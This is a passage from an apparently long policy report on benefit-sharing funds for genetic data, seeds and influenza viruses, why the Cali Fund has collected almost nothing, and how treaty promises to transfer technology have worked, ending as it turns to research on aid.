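Companies can now develop products from an organism's genetic data without handling the organism, which makes it even harder to trace a product to the organism's country of origin. Governments have responded by setting up a common fund that companies can pay into wherever the data originated. Seed breeders and makers of influenza vaccines already had their own shared schemes. Results have varied enormously. By October 2026 the new fund for genetic data had received $7,085, while the influenza scheme had collected more than $200 million.

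### Genes without samples

Digital sequence information, or DSI, is genetic data such as the sequence of an organism's DNA. Once scientists have read a sequence from a sample, they usually put it in a public database, where anyone can download it for free. A company can then order a synthetic copy of a gene, or insert the gene into yeast so that the yeast makes a substance the company wants. In 2022 a team that included the chemical engineer Jay Keasling used engineered yeast to make the two compounds that chemists can combine into vinblastine, one of the periwinkle drugs.

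The Nagoya Protocol was written for physical samples. If the German company in the earlier example downloaded the Ethiopian shrub's genetic sequence instead of collecting the shrub, it would not need a permit or a contract unless Ethiopia's own law covered data. It would also have no certificate to show a checkpoint in Germany.

Contracts would be hard to extend to genetic sequence data. A researcher may compare one sequence with millions of others in an afternoon, and most of those sequences will contribute nothing to any product. Negotiating terms with every country of origin would be impossible, and charging for each download would end the free exchange that makes the databases useful.

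Governments therefore agreed in December 2022, at the fifteenth conference of the CBD's parties (COP15), to share the benefits of DSI collectively. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, described the decision as a way to adapt the CBD to technological change. The governments worked out the details two years later at COP16 in Cali, Colombia, and named the resulting fund after the city.

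### What companies should pay

The Cali Fund opened in February 2025. According to its *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report*, a company should contribute if it benefits from DSI, directly or indirectly, and exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: total assets of $20 million, sales of $50 million and profits of $5 million. The relevant industries include drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding.

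The suggested payment is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue each year. The two are equal when a company's profits are 10% of its revenue, so a company with a higher profit margin pays less by using revenue. Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, applied both rates to the drug company AstraZeneca, which had revenue of £41 billion and pre-tax profits of £6.6 billion in 2024. It would pay £41 million on revenue or £66 million on profits.

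The fund does not require companies to work out which sequences they used, or countries to prove that a product came from their forests. At least half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities, who decide what they need. These communities can be in rich or poor countries. The rest supports conservation, sustainable use and benefit-sharing in developing countries.

This design avoids many of the problems with individual contracts. Companies cannot make providers compete to offer the lowest terms, and royalties cannot pile up on a product with many ingredients. The fund could collect money every year, rather than only when one sample in thousands becomes a drug.

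But payment is voluntary. Many African and Latin American countries wanted a binding obligation, and some negotiating texts said that companies "will" or "shall" pay, but the final decision says that they "should". It also invites, but does not require, governments to pass laws or create incentives that would make companies more likely to contribute.

### The first twenty months

Three companies had contributed to the fund by 20 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The British firm Prozomix gave $5,000, E-BIOM of Belgium gave $1,085, and TierraViva AI, also British, gave $1,000. Two others had pledged a further $3,571.

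A company just over the thresholds for sales and profits would owe about $50,000 a year, seven times what the fund had received in total. If Prozomix paid the suggested rate, its revenue was about $5 million or its profits about $500,000. The donors therefore seem to be too small for the rules to cover. The first donor, TierraViva AI, was also run by someone who already believed in the idea. Chase-Lubitz (2026), in *The problem with ‘zombie funds’*, reports that its head, Paul Oldham, had worked on the early research for the fund.

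International funds often miss their targets, but rarely by as much as the Cali Fund. Chase-Lubitz found that the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries cope with climate change, had received about $135 million in new pledges against a goal of $300 million. A new fund for tropical forests had attracted $6.7 billion of its $25 billion goal. People usually mention a figure of $1 billion a year for the Cali Fund, which has received less than a thousandth of 1% of that.

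That figure was never an official target. Siva Thambisetty, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE) who helped design how the fund would operate, told Chase-Lubitz that a stated goal of, say, $2 billion a year "would have focused minds". Governments also set no minimum for company payments below which they would have to reconsider the fund's design.

Running the fund has cost public money. Governments approved a secretariat for it but did not provide enough money to set one up, so the CBD's own staff have done the work part-time. They selected a steering committee from 95 nominations, organised its meetings and helped it write rules of procedure, conflict-of-interest guidelines and an operations manual. Bringing the committee to Bonn for a meeting in September 2025 almost certainly cost more than companies have paid into the fund.

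### Why companies have not paid

A company that contributes gains very little over one that does not, and both can still use the database for free. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP, in an article published by The Straits Times, that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed a law to encourage contributions, or was even discussing one.

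Companies also worry about paying twice. A contributor is supposed to receive a certificate showing that it has shared the benefits of the DSI it used, but a country with its own rules on genetic data might not accept it. Others want safeguards over how the money is spent. The drug industry's global trade body, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations, says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use data to discover medicines.

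Some of these complaints are reasonable. A certificate is worth much less if it protects a company in only some countries, and a drug company may use public sequences mainly to rule out ideas that do not work. But these complaints do not explain why so few companies have made even a small payment while they wait for the details. The competitive disadvantage is a better explanation, because it would remain even if governments resolved every other complaint.

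The industry had also lobbied for a voluntary scheme. Dwyer used freedom of information law to obtain emails between the British environment department, two drug companies and their trade association. In August 2024, GSK told the department that a simple charge on revenue would be disproportionate and could hinder new medicines and vaccines. It preferred a subscription for organisations that use the databases, which would spread the cost across more contributors.

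In October 2024, days before COP16, the head of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) urged the government not to agree the details of a fund yet. If the government had to agree to something, the association wanted it to support a voluntary option that Japan and South Korea had proposed.

After COP16 produced a voluntary fund, British officials looked for early contributors. They approached AstraZeneca in December 2024, but the company was still assessing its position and declined a meeting the following month. GSK had nobody available for the meeting and was waiting for more information. In March 2025 the ABPI told the government that the fund was unlikely to attract significant contributions. It also asked Britain to discourage countries from implementing the scheme through their own laws, because conflicting national rules would weaken the incentive to pay.

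The emails show that the industry got much of what it asked for, but they do not prove that lobbying was the reason. They cover only one country, and two governments already supported the voluntary option. They are stronger evidence about what happened afterwards. The ABPI wanted payment to remain voluntary and opposed the national laws that could have made it compulsory, while also saying that companies had little reason to pay.

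The British government had already studied an alternative, a compulsory levy of 1% on the profits of large British companies dependent on DSI. The consultancy ICF estimated in July 2024 that the levy would raise nearly £64 million a year. ICF expected it to discourage innovation somewhat, but less than a flat fee or a subscription would. ICF's revenue estimate looks low beside Dwyer's, since 1% of AstraZeneca's and GSK's profits alone would come to about £101 million. ICF may have counted only profits made in Britain. If so, the gap shows how much a national levy can miss when companies earn most of their money elsewhere.

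### How much could the fund raise?

Agata Makowska-Curran of the LSE made the most detailed estimate in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action* (June 2026). She identified 21,690 companies in 100 countries that were large enough to pay and worked in one of seven sectors that depend on DSI, then applied the suggested rates to each company's accounts. If all of them paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, or an average of about $166,000 per company.

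She then estimated how many would pay voluntarily, allowing for how much each sector uses genetic data, how exposed its reputation is and how willing it has been to join similar schemes. This reduced the total to $929 million. Experience with other voluntary schemes suggests that companies join slowly, and a slow start could cost the fund $3.9 billion over its first decade.

The full-participation figure is probably more reliable because it depends mainly on company accounts and a published rate. The lower figure, $929 million, requires a guess about how much companies will contribute, and so far they have contributed far less than it assumes. It may still prove about right if governments introduce incentives, but it is better read as what a successful voluntary scheme might raise than as a forecast for this one.

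A few companies would provide much of the money. Under full participation, the 100 largest contributors would provide 27.6% of the total, at about $10 million each. The pharmaceutical sector and the information and AI services sector would together provide 51%, or roughly $1.8 billion. If participation is voluntary, drug companies would supply nearly half the income, so a decision by their trade body not to support the fund could matter more than the decisions of thousands of smaller firms.

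The large share expected from information and AI services depends on a broad idea of who benefits from DSI. Some AI developers clearly do, such as Google DeepMind, which used public biological databases to train AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. But the suggested rates apply to a whole company, and a technology company may earn most of its revenue from advertising or office software. It could argue that it owes money only for its work in biology. Governments have not settled what "indirect use" means, so this part of the $3.6 billion is particularly uncertain.

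The choice between profits and revenue also makes the income unstable. Makowska-Curran found that companies in most sectors would pay on profits, and that many have profits close to zero, so they could owe money one year and nothing the next. Most eligible drug companies would pay on revenue, as expected given their high profit margins. She concluded that a charge on revenue would be steadier for every sector and harder for companies to reduce through tax planning.

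### Who would receive the money

The Cali Fund also needs a formula for dividing its income among countries, and the choice of formula matters as much as who pays. The fund could reward the countries where the genetic data originated. Makowska-Curran calculated that prioritizing origin would send nearly half of the money to wealthy research economies and only 6.4% to African countries. This is probably because rich countries have sequenced far more of their own organisms.

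Treating benefit-sharing as payment for something taken would, if applied consistently to DSI, favour countries with many laboratories over countries with many species. A fund meant to help poor countries protect forests has to distribute money on some other basis, such as need or the amount of biodiversity a country looks after.

Even after governments agree on the principle, the choice of formula can change how much each country gets. Suppose a formula divides money between two countries by number of species, and one has 10,000 species and the other 1,000. If the shares are proportional, the first country gets 91%. If the formula uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of very large numbers, the first country gets 57%. The stated weight for species is the same in both cases. In Makowska-Curran's analysis, choices of this kind moved up to 13 percentage points of the money away from Western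 countries without changing any stated weight.

### What governments decided in Yerevan

Governments returned to these issues at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Near the end, ministers from Zimbabwe and Norway led talks on the remaining disagreements. The COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)* asked ministers whether the scheme should start operating now or wait until its rules were more refined. It also asked whether companies should pay on their total revenue or be allowed to pay only on revenue from products that use DSI.

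On the second question, a company with revenue of $10 billion, of which $2 billion came from products developed with DSI, would owe $10 million if all its revenue counted and $2 million if only revenue from those products did. Counting only those products would be fairer to a company that rarely uses genetic data. But someone would have to decide which products count, and the company would know far more about that than anyone checking its figures.

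The president's draft decision, published as the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the existing rates and postponed most of the difficult questions. A new working group would develop the scheme and report to COP18 in 2028, if there was money for it to meet. Governments and others would submit views on what "direct and indirect use" means and whether companies should be able to pay according to particular products or services. The steering committee could start issuing annual certificates on a transitional basis while governments worked out their legal effect.

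The draft also included a temporary formula for spending the money before COP18, which would apply only if the fund reached $150 million. The table shows how the formula would divide that amount.

| Recipients and basis | Share of the fund | From $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and transition countries, in equal shares | 10% | $15 million |
| The same countries, with more for those with lower incomes | 5% | $7.5 million |
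| The same countries, according to a biodiversity index | 35% | $52.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in those countries | 45% | $67.5 million |
| Indigenous peoples and local communities in developed countries | 5% | $7.5 million |

The index comes from the Global Environment Facility, the main international fund for environmental treaties. Because the draft uses the same formula to divide the communities' 45% among countries, the index would determine where about two-thirds of the money went. Where the data came from would not matter, which avoids the result Makowska-Curran warned about. Depending on national law, communities could receive their share directly, through their governments, or both. In countries where the government distrusts its indigenous population, national law could therefore decide whether the money reaches them.

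According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), countries approved all the major texts in the final session. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) reports that nobody objected to the presidency's compromise proposals on the disputed points. The adopted decision on DSI therefore probably follows the draft closely, though its final wording may differ.

If it does, governments chose to keep the fund open without giving companies a stronger reason to pay. The $150 million condition is about 21,000 times what the fund had received. The interim certificates may help a little, since they would give companies something in return for paying. But the draft didn't change national laws on DSI, so companies still risked paying twice.

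Other sources of conservation money did better at the same conference. The CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in newly announced funding, including $560 million through the Global Environment Facility. Announced funding can take years to be spent, but these announcements came from institutions with an established way of collecting money.

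### Seeds

Plant breeding has had a common system for much longer. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty, took effect in 2004. Its members pool the seed collections they control for 64 food and forage crops, and anyone who takes seeds from the pool for research or breeding signs a standard contract. This suits farming because a modern wheat variety may have dozens of ancestors from different countries. Gene banks have sent out more than six million samples under this contract.

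A breeder must pay 0.77% of sales if it sells a new variety that contains material from the pool and stops others from using that variety for further breeding, for instance with a patent. A company with $10 million in sales of such a wheat would owe $77,000. If others remain free to breed from the variety, payment is voluntary. Alternatively, a breeder can choose to pay 0.5% of sales on all its products from that crop, whether or not they contain material from the pool.

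The treaty charges only breeders that close off their varieties, because those that leave them open are already sharing something valuable with other breeders. Traditional plant breeders' rights, unlike many patents, allow competitors to breed from a protected variety, so much of the commercial seed trade can use the pool without owing anything.

The treaty's managers had hoped to raise $116 million by the end of 2014. The money came in far more slowly, nearly all of it from governments. Norway, for example, gives an amount equal to 0.1% of the value of seed sold in the country each year. The first sizeable payment from a company's sales did not arrive until 2018, when the Dutch vegetable-seed business Nunhems paid about $119,000.

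Part of the delay is unavoidable, because breeding a new variety often takes a decade or more. But companies can also avoid the charge altogether by using their own collections, getting seeds from outside the pool, leaving the finished variety unrestricted, or, increasingly, working from sequence data. The seeds in the pool are useful, but a large breeder can usually manage without any particular one.

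Governments began discussing reforms in 2013. The talks broke down in 2019, largely over sequence data and payment rates, and resumed in 2022. The package before the treaty's governing body in Lima in November 2025 proposed extending the pool to all plants used for food and agriculture. It also proposed a subscription, under which a company would pay a percentage of its seed sales every year for access to the whole pool. A subscription would remove the need to trace a new variety's ancestors and would bring in money before the variety reached the market. Companies that wanted nothing from the pool could still choose not to subscribe.

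### Influenza viruses

The influenza scheme grew out of Indonesia's decision in early 2007 to stop sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford in a pandemic. Scientists elsewhere needed the samples to follow how the virus was changing, so the refusal worried governments far beyond Indonesia.

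After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers agreed to share some of the benefits.

Manufacturers that use the WHO laboratory network pay an annual contribution, and larger sellers of influenza products pay more. Together they are supposed to cover half of the network's running costs, which WHO put at about $56 million a year, so they owe around $28 million a year. Most of the money goes to laboratories, surveillance and other preparations in countries that need them, and some is held back for pandemic response. Companies paid more than $200 million in the first ten years. Governments reported $53 million under the Nagoya Protocol over more than a decade, which is less than two years of full contributions from manufacturers.

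A manufacturer that wants a physical virus sample from the network also signs a contract with WHO. A vaccine maker has to choose at least two commitments from a list, such as donating 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserving another 10% at affordable prices, or licensing its technology. These commitments could be worth far more than the annual payments, but they are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. In a pandemic, a government might block vaccine exports until its own citizens had been vaccinated, whatever the manufacturer had promised.

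Sequence data weakens this scheme too. The framework's definition of covered materials does not include genetic sequences. When Chinese scientists published the sequence of a dangerous new bird flu, H7N9, in March 2013, researchers at Novartis and partner institutions used the data to make a synthetic vaccine virus within about a week. Working without a sample could save many lives in a pandemic, but it also lets a company avoid the contract, which is triggered by receiving one. The annual contribution is less exposed because it depends on using the network, not on receiving a particular virus.

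### A wider scheme for pathogens

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this approach to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, outlines a system for sharing pathogens and the benefits of using them. The system covers sequence data as well as samples. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, donating at least half and supplying the rest at affordable prices. They would also make annual payments.

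The Assembly left the working rules to an annex, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the dispute over sharing pathogens delays the rest of the agreement. Many developing countries wanted every user of the data to register and accept a standard contract. Several developed countries preferred to keep databases open and worried that such conditions would slow research in an emergency.

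The disagreement is over whether scientists should have to register before downloading a new virus's sequence. If they can download it anonymously, a vaccine company can begin work without promising anything, which is the same weakness that left the Cali Fund empty. If they have to register first, the system can offer access in exchange for the company's commitment, but some researchers may get the data later or not at all.

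### Why the influenza scheme collects money

The influenza scheme is not a treaty, and its payment rates are no harder to enforce than the Plant Treaty's. Its main advantage seems to be that manufacturers need something from it regularly. The influenza virus changes constantly, and the network tracks the changes and prepares viruses that companies can use to make vaccines. A manufacturer that fell out with the network would put its core business at risk. A seed company can often find its material elsewhere, and a user of DSI already has everything it wants for free.

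The amounts also seem easier for companies to accept. Influenza manufacturers pay half the cost of a service they use, and they are few enough to notice if a competitor stops paying. The Cali Fund would need thousands of companies in very different industries to pay for conservation that brings most of them no direct benefit. There are too few schemes to tell how much each of these differences matters, but free access combined with voluntary payment has raised very little money from both seeds and sequences.

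A reliable scheme may still raise little money. Linking payments to the cost of a laboratory network keeps them acceptable, but also limits them to about $28 million a year, less than 1% of what the Cali Fund could raise with full participation. To collect billions, governments would probably have to legally require companies to pay in the countries where they are based or sell their products. That would solve the problem of competitors who do not pay, at least in those markets, and make the contribution very close to a tax.

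The windfall clause is stronger than the Cali Fund in one respect, because a company would choose only once, when it signed, and would then be bound to pay under the windfall function. But a company can refuse to sign, just as it can refuse to donate to the Cali Fund, and it would keep its customers, chips and data and gain an advantage over any rival that agreed. Because the clause counts total profits, a signatory could not avoid paying by disputing which products are covered. The clause would still miss any value that never became a signatory's profit, such as value that went to customers through lower prices or that the signatory spent on growth. OpenAI, with revenue of about $40 billion a year, would pay about $40 million at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1% and nothing under the windfall clause.

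## What became of treaty promises to transfer technology?

Developing countries wanted technology from the CBD as well as money. With their own laboratories and skills, they could develop products from their organisms instead of waiting for a foreign company to pay a royalty. The CBD and the Nagoya Protocol both include promises to help with this, as do treaties on the deep seabed, trade and climate.

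### What the biodiversity treaties promise

Article 16 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Access to and Transfer of Technology*, commits each government to "provide and/or facilitate" the transfer of technologies that help to conserve biodiversity or that make use of genetic resources. Developing countries are to get them on "fair and most favourable terms". On its own, that phrase might mean that a German company with a patented process for extracting plant compounds had to license it to Ethiopia more cheaply than to anyone else.

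The rest of the article rules this out. Concessional terms apply only "where mutually agreed", so the company can decline to offer them. If a technology is patented, the terms of transfer must be consistent with "adequate and effective protection" of the patent. A patent owner can stop others from using the invention and, outside special cases such as compulsory licences, can refuse to license it at any price. A country that provided the genetic resource has a somewhat better claim, because governments must aim to give it access to technology that uses the resource, including patented technology. But that access is also on mutually agreed terms.

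The other difficulty is that governments made the promise, but companies own most of the technology. Article 16 therefore requires each government to take measures, "as appropriate", with the aim that its private sector facilitates transfer. A government could meet that requirement by publishing guidelines, even if no company followed them.

*Technology transfer* (Ntona, 2017) traces this wording to a disagreement between developed and developing countries over whether transfer should come at the expense of intellectual property. The resulting compromise works better for conservation methods than for biotechnologies. Methods of conserving species are usually in the public domain, so a government can pass them on itself. The biotechnologies a country would need to turn its plants into products are often patented, and governments have less leverage over the companies that own them.

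Ntona notes that commentators broadly accept that intellectual property can help technology transfer as well as hinder it. An owner may be more willing to license a patented process to a country whose courts will stop a third company from copying it. Such protection helps a country more if it has something to offer the owner in return, such as a market or a skilled partner.

The CBD also never defines "technology transfer", which can cover machinery, a licence, a training course or a database. In 2008 the CBD's Secretariat found that transfer had been inconsistent and was shifting towards "softer" forms, mainly information sharing and unpatented technologies. These are the easiest for governments to give, and critics complained that they did little to help countries adapt technologies to local conditions.

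The Nagoya Protocol made many duties under the Convention on Biological Diversity more specific, but not the duty to transfer technology. Under the protocol's *Article 23. Technology Transfer, Collaboration and Cooperation*, countries "shall collaborate and cooperate" in research. This is a real obligation, but a single joint project might satisfy it. Countries only "undertake to promote and encourage" access to technology and its transfer. Joint work should take place in the country that provided the resource "where possible and appropriate". Article 23 does not mention patents, prices or private companies.

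### How much cooperation followed

In February 2018, 46 of the Protocol's 105 Parties (44%) were cooperating in research as Article 23 requires. By March 2026, 66 of 142 (46%) were, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's analysis of national reports. The true proportion could be as high as 79%, because the analysis counts the 46 Parties that had not filed a report as not cooperating. Among the 96 that had reported, it was 69%.

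The measure is also very easy to meet. Finland reported a project in which Nordic experts wrote guidance on managing genetic resources, and Czechia reported taking part in EU research programmes. Neither form of cooperation moves technology to a poor country, yet each counts the same as Malawi's partnership with British institutions, which left Malawi with DNA sequencing equipment, facilities for freezing biological samples and a mobile laboratory. The number of Parties that reported receiving access to technology, 32, is a better indication, though it also does not show how much each one received.

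Some countries have stopped relying on goodwill and made sharing technology a condition of getting samples. Malaysia's law requires foreign researchers to work with a local institution. Cameroon writes cooperation into its contracts, and says this enabled its national institutions to extract and sequence DNA. This approach depends on a country having something researchers want, and it probably secures research methods more easily than a company's manufacturing process.

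Parties gave several reasons why cooperation had not achieved more. Many laboratories lack the equipment and skills to adopt advanced technology. Projects are short and depend on donors, so the money often ends soon after staff are trained, and trained staff leave. Ministries do not coordinate, and some countries lack the legal framework or the negotiators to include technology transfer in a contract. Parties did not mention patents, but this doesn't show that patents are harmless, because a country without a working laboratory is unlikely to get as far as asking for a patent licence.

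Developing countries were still pressing the issue in 2026. At CBD talks in Nairobi in July, Fiji, speaking for the Pacific's small island states, asked for technology transfer to keep pace with what countries needed to do (Nyingi and Kantai, 2026, *Summary of the 28th Meeting of the CBD Subsidiary Body*). China and several African countries wanted the meeting to recognise that support was not growing fast enough.

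### Comoros and PharmaMar

One of the more encouraging cases is Comoros, a small island state between Madagascar and Mozambique. It made an agreement with PharmaMar, a Spanish company that develops cancer drugs from marine organisms. PharmaMar's best-known drug, trabectedin, originally came from a sea squirt.

Comoros reported to the Convention on Biological Diversity that the partnership had trained divers and taxonomists, supplied laboratory equipment and paid for doctoral studies. Comorians and the company also studied marine invertebrates together. The programme trained local instructors so that they could continue teaching these skills.

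The parts of this arrangement support one another. A laboratory is more useful to a country that has divers to collect specimens and taxonomists to identify them, and doctoral students can use it for their own research. If one specialist leaves, a local trainer can teach another. The partnership therefore addressed at least three of the problems other countries complained of: poor laboratories, short projects and staff turnover.

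PharmaMar also had its own reasons to train Comorians well. A company searching the sea for drugs needs people who can find an animal, identify it and find it again if the first sample looks promising. Teaching Comorians to do this probably cost less than sending Spanish teams each time. The company gains much less from teaching them to run clinical trials or manufacture a drug, which suggests that the transfer would stop short of those skills. Comoros did not report any such training.

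The evidence is thin, since it is the government's own account and gives no dates, sums or number of people trained, and a partner country has some reason to be polite. Still, the case suggests that a company will readily transfer skills when it needs the recipient to have them. Comoros had not finished setting up its ABS rules, so a complete set of rules was evidently not a precondition for the transfer.

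### Compulsory transfer on the seabed

Governments had made a much stronger promise in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982. The convention treats the minerals of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and it provided for an international company, the Enterprise, to mine some of them on behalf of all countries. The Enterprise would have had no mining technology, so the convention required private miners to supply it.

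Any company that wanted a contract to mine the international seabed had to promise to make its technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms". The duty applied if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market, and it lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Developing countries planning to mine certain reserved areas could benefit in the same way. If the technology belonged to someone else, the miner could not use it there without a written assurance that the owner would also share it.

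This largely solved the problem that weakens Article 16. The duty fell on the company, as a condition of something it wanted, and extended to the real owner of the technology. Disputes over the terms could go to binding arbitration.

Compulsory transfer also helped to keep away the countries whose companies had the technology. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention, and most other industrialised countries did not ratify it. They also objected to other parts of the mining rules, including limits on production and the way decisions would be made, but compulsory transfer was among the main American objections. By late 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention for it to take effect, nearly all of them developing countries. They faced a seabed regime in which very few members could mine the seabed or pay for the institutions.

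In July 1994, four months before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that rewrote the mining rules. Under the agreement, the article on compulsory transfer "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must instead try to buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. If they fail, the International Seabed Authority, which administers the minerals, may ask miners and their governments to cooperate in a way consistent with "the effective protection of intellectual property rights". The wording is very close to that of Article 16.

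Germany, Japan and Britain then joined, though the United States still has not ratified. Nobody had begun commercial mining on the deep seabed by 1994, so the stronger rule was never tried, and nobody knows whether the Enterprise could have used the machines. Developing countries could not keep the strict rule while the owners of the technology could stay outside the treaty. But they gave up less than it might seem, because low metal prices had by then made seabed mining a distant prospect.

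### Incentives under the trade rules

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in 1995. It requires members to protect patents and other intellectual property to a common minimum standard, with extra time for poorer countries. In return, under Article 66.2, developed countries "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to encourage technology transfer to the least developed countries, so that those countries can build "a sound and viable technological base". The Nagoya Protocol later used almost the same phrase.

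This wording avoids promising technology that companies own. A government may not be able to order a company to share a process, but it can offer a tax break, a grant or an export guarantee to a company that does. Article 66.2 is also mandatory. If unclear ownership were the main reason such promises fail, it should have done better than the others.

Suerie Moon, a researcher on global health and trade, examined what developed countries had told the WTO they were doing to encourage technology transfer to its least developed members. Her 2008 study, *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, covers reports from 1999 to 2007. Many countries reported irregularly or not at all, even after WTO members agreed in 2003 that they should report every year. Fewer than a third of the programmes they listed specifically targeted the least developed members, and some of those did not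 involve technology transfer. About a fifth of all the listed programmes clearly met both conditions.

Governments could list so much because TRIPS, like the CBD, does not define technology transfer. A report could list an existing aid programme for a middle-income country alongside a grant to a company training engineers in Bangladesh. Moon concluded that the reports contained too little information to show whether Article 66.2 had increased transfer. Even a good programme is not evidence that the article worked if the government would have run it anyway. In 2011 she proposed a monitoring system to determine whether the transfer was meaningful.

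Even the reports that were filed were hard to challenge, because developed countries wrote them and decided what to count, and the least developed countries had few staff in Geneva. A developed country could therefore comply on paper at almost no cost.

### The climate technology centre

In the UN climate convention of 1992, developed countries similarly promised to take "all practicable steps" to promote, facilitate and finance the transfer of environmentally sound technology. In 2010 governments added a Technology Mechanism to carry this out. It consists of a policy committee and the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which has helped individual countries since about 2014.

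A developing country's designated office asks the centre for help, for instance with planning a mini-grid or a flood-warning system. The centre's staff work out with the country what it needs, then pay an organisation in the network to provide the help. Each project can cost up to $250,000. The result is usually a study, a plan, training or a draft policy, and the country must find other funding for equipment.

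This has advantages over the promises in the CBD and TRIPS. The recipient chooses what to ask for, someone is responsible for answering, and an outsider can check whether the help arrived. Independent reviews in 2017 and 2021 were fairly positive about the centre's work, but both found that a shortage of secure funding limited it.

The centre's planners had expected to need about $100 million for the first five years, and donors gave much less. Even with the full amount, $20 million a year, the centre could have funded at most 80 projects of the maximum size each year, and only if it spent nothing on its own staff. With about 150 developing countries eligible, that is roughly one project per country every two years. Contributions are voluntary, so the centre also could not easily plan several years of work in one place.

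A $250,000 study can be very valuable if it leads a bank to finance a power project, but without that finance the country has only a report. The centre is therefore best seen as help with choosing and preparing for technology, which is useful but considerably less than the convention promised.

### Why equipment and licences are not enough

More money and stricter duties would not have been enough on their own. Recipients also need the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use what they are given, which together are called absorptive capacity. The economist Wesley Cohen and the management scholar Daniel Levinthal popularised the term in a 1990 paper about companies. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

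The same applies to countries. Those with the most to learn are the least able to learn from a manual or a patent, which makes catching up harder. Hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence about equipment. Lora Perry and Robert Malkin (2011) collected inventories covering about 112,000 pieces of medical equipment in 16 developing countries and found that 38% were out of service. The main causes were a lack of trained staff, poor equipment management, and inadequate infrastructure, such as unreliable power. A DNA sequencer can go out of service for the same reasons, and it also needs a steady supply of expensive chemicals.

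A different problem with licences is that much of the knowledge needed to use a technology is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. Although the design was public and the scientists were experts, he found that the only teams to succeed had been in personal contact with someone from a laboratory that already had a working laser. Ntona makes a related point about biodiversity, where most newer technologies consist largely of human skills.

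COVID-19 vaccines show what a patent pledge can achieve without this kind of help. In October 2020 the American company Moderna said it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. That removed a legal risk for other manufacturers but did not give them the know-how to make the vaccine. The World Health Organization then supported a South African company, Afrigen, in making its own version from public information. Afrigen produced it at laboratory scale by early 2022 without Moderna's help, more than a year after Moderna's vaccine came into use. It still had to learn to manufacture the vaccine in quantity and test it in people.

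Afrigen's success also shows that a supposed lack of absorptive capacity can be a poor excuse for withholding technology. A company that does not want to share can always argue that the recipients are not ready, even though some of them will be. People also acquire this capacity largely by working with the technology, so a country made to wait until it is ready may never become ready. This favours joint research and long placements over gifts of equipment and one-week courses, although joint research and placements cost more and reach fewer people.

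### Chips, models and export controls

The AI proposals meet these conditions to varying degrees. Governments can keep a promise of subsidised computing power more easily than the promise in Article 16, because they can buy the computing from its owners, but its value depends on the recipient. GovAI distinguishes direct access to remote hardware, which suits skilled developers, from platforms with ready-made tools, which require less skill but allow less control. Access to a finished model through an app or API requires the least capacity but also transfers the least, since users learn to operate the system, not to build one. Open weights come closest to a real transfer, because local engineers can study and adapt the model and nobody has to negotiate a licence for each country. But weights do not include the experience of the people who trained the model. A programme that offered any of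 these without several years of paid joint work would repeat the mistake of sending a sequencer to a laboratory with nobody to run it. Export controls add an obstacle that the biodiversity treaties hardly faced. Under the CBD, governments promised technology that companies did not want to share, whereas the United States now forbids companies to export some advanced chips, above all to China, that they would gladly sell. GovAI acknowledges that such policies mainly limit the spread of AI resources. A government that wanted to share computing power abroad would therefore have to exempt the recipients from its own controls.

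## What does research on aid say about spending a very large fund?

Money is easier to transfer than technology because no company has to give up a patent. Governments have been sending money to poorer countries for more than sixty years, so researchers have plenty of evidence about its effects.

A windfall payment could also be similar in scale to today's aid, relative to the world economy. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example for 2060, a single company would owe $488 billion, or 0.18% of world output. Official aid from the main donor countries came to $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That is about 0.14% of the world output that the IMF projects for 2026.

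### Does aid make countries grow?

In the late 1990s two World Bank economists seemed to have found out when aid works. Burnside and Dollar (1997), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, studied 56 developing countries over six four-year periods between 1970 and 1993. They scored each country's policies on its budget balance, inflation and openness to trade, then tested whether aid did more for growth where the score was high. Leaving out the other influences on growth, their equation was:

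growth = a × aid + b × (aid × policy score)

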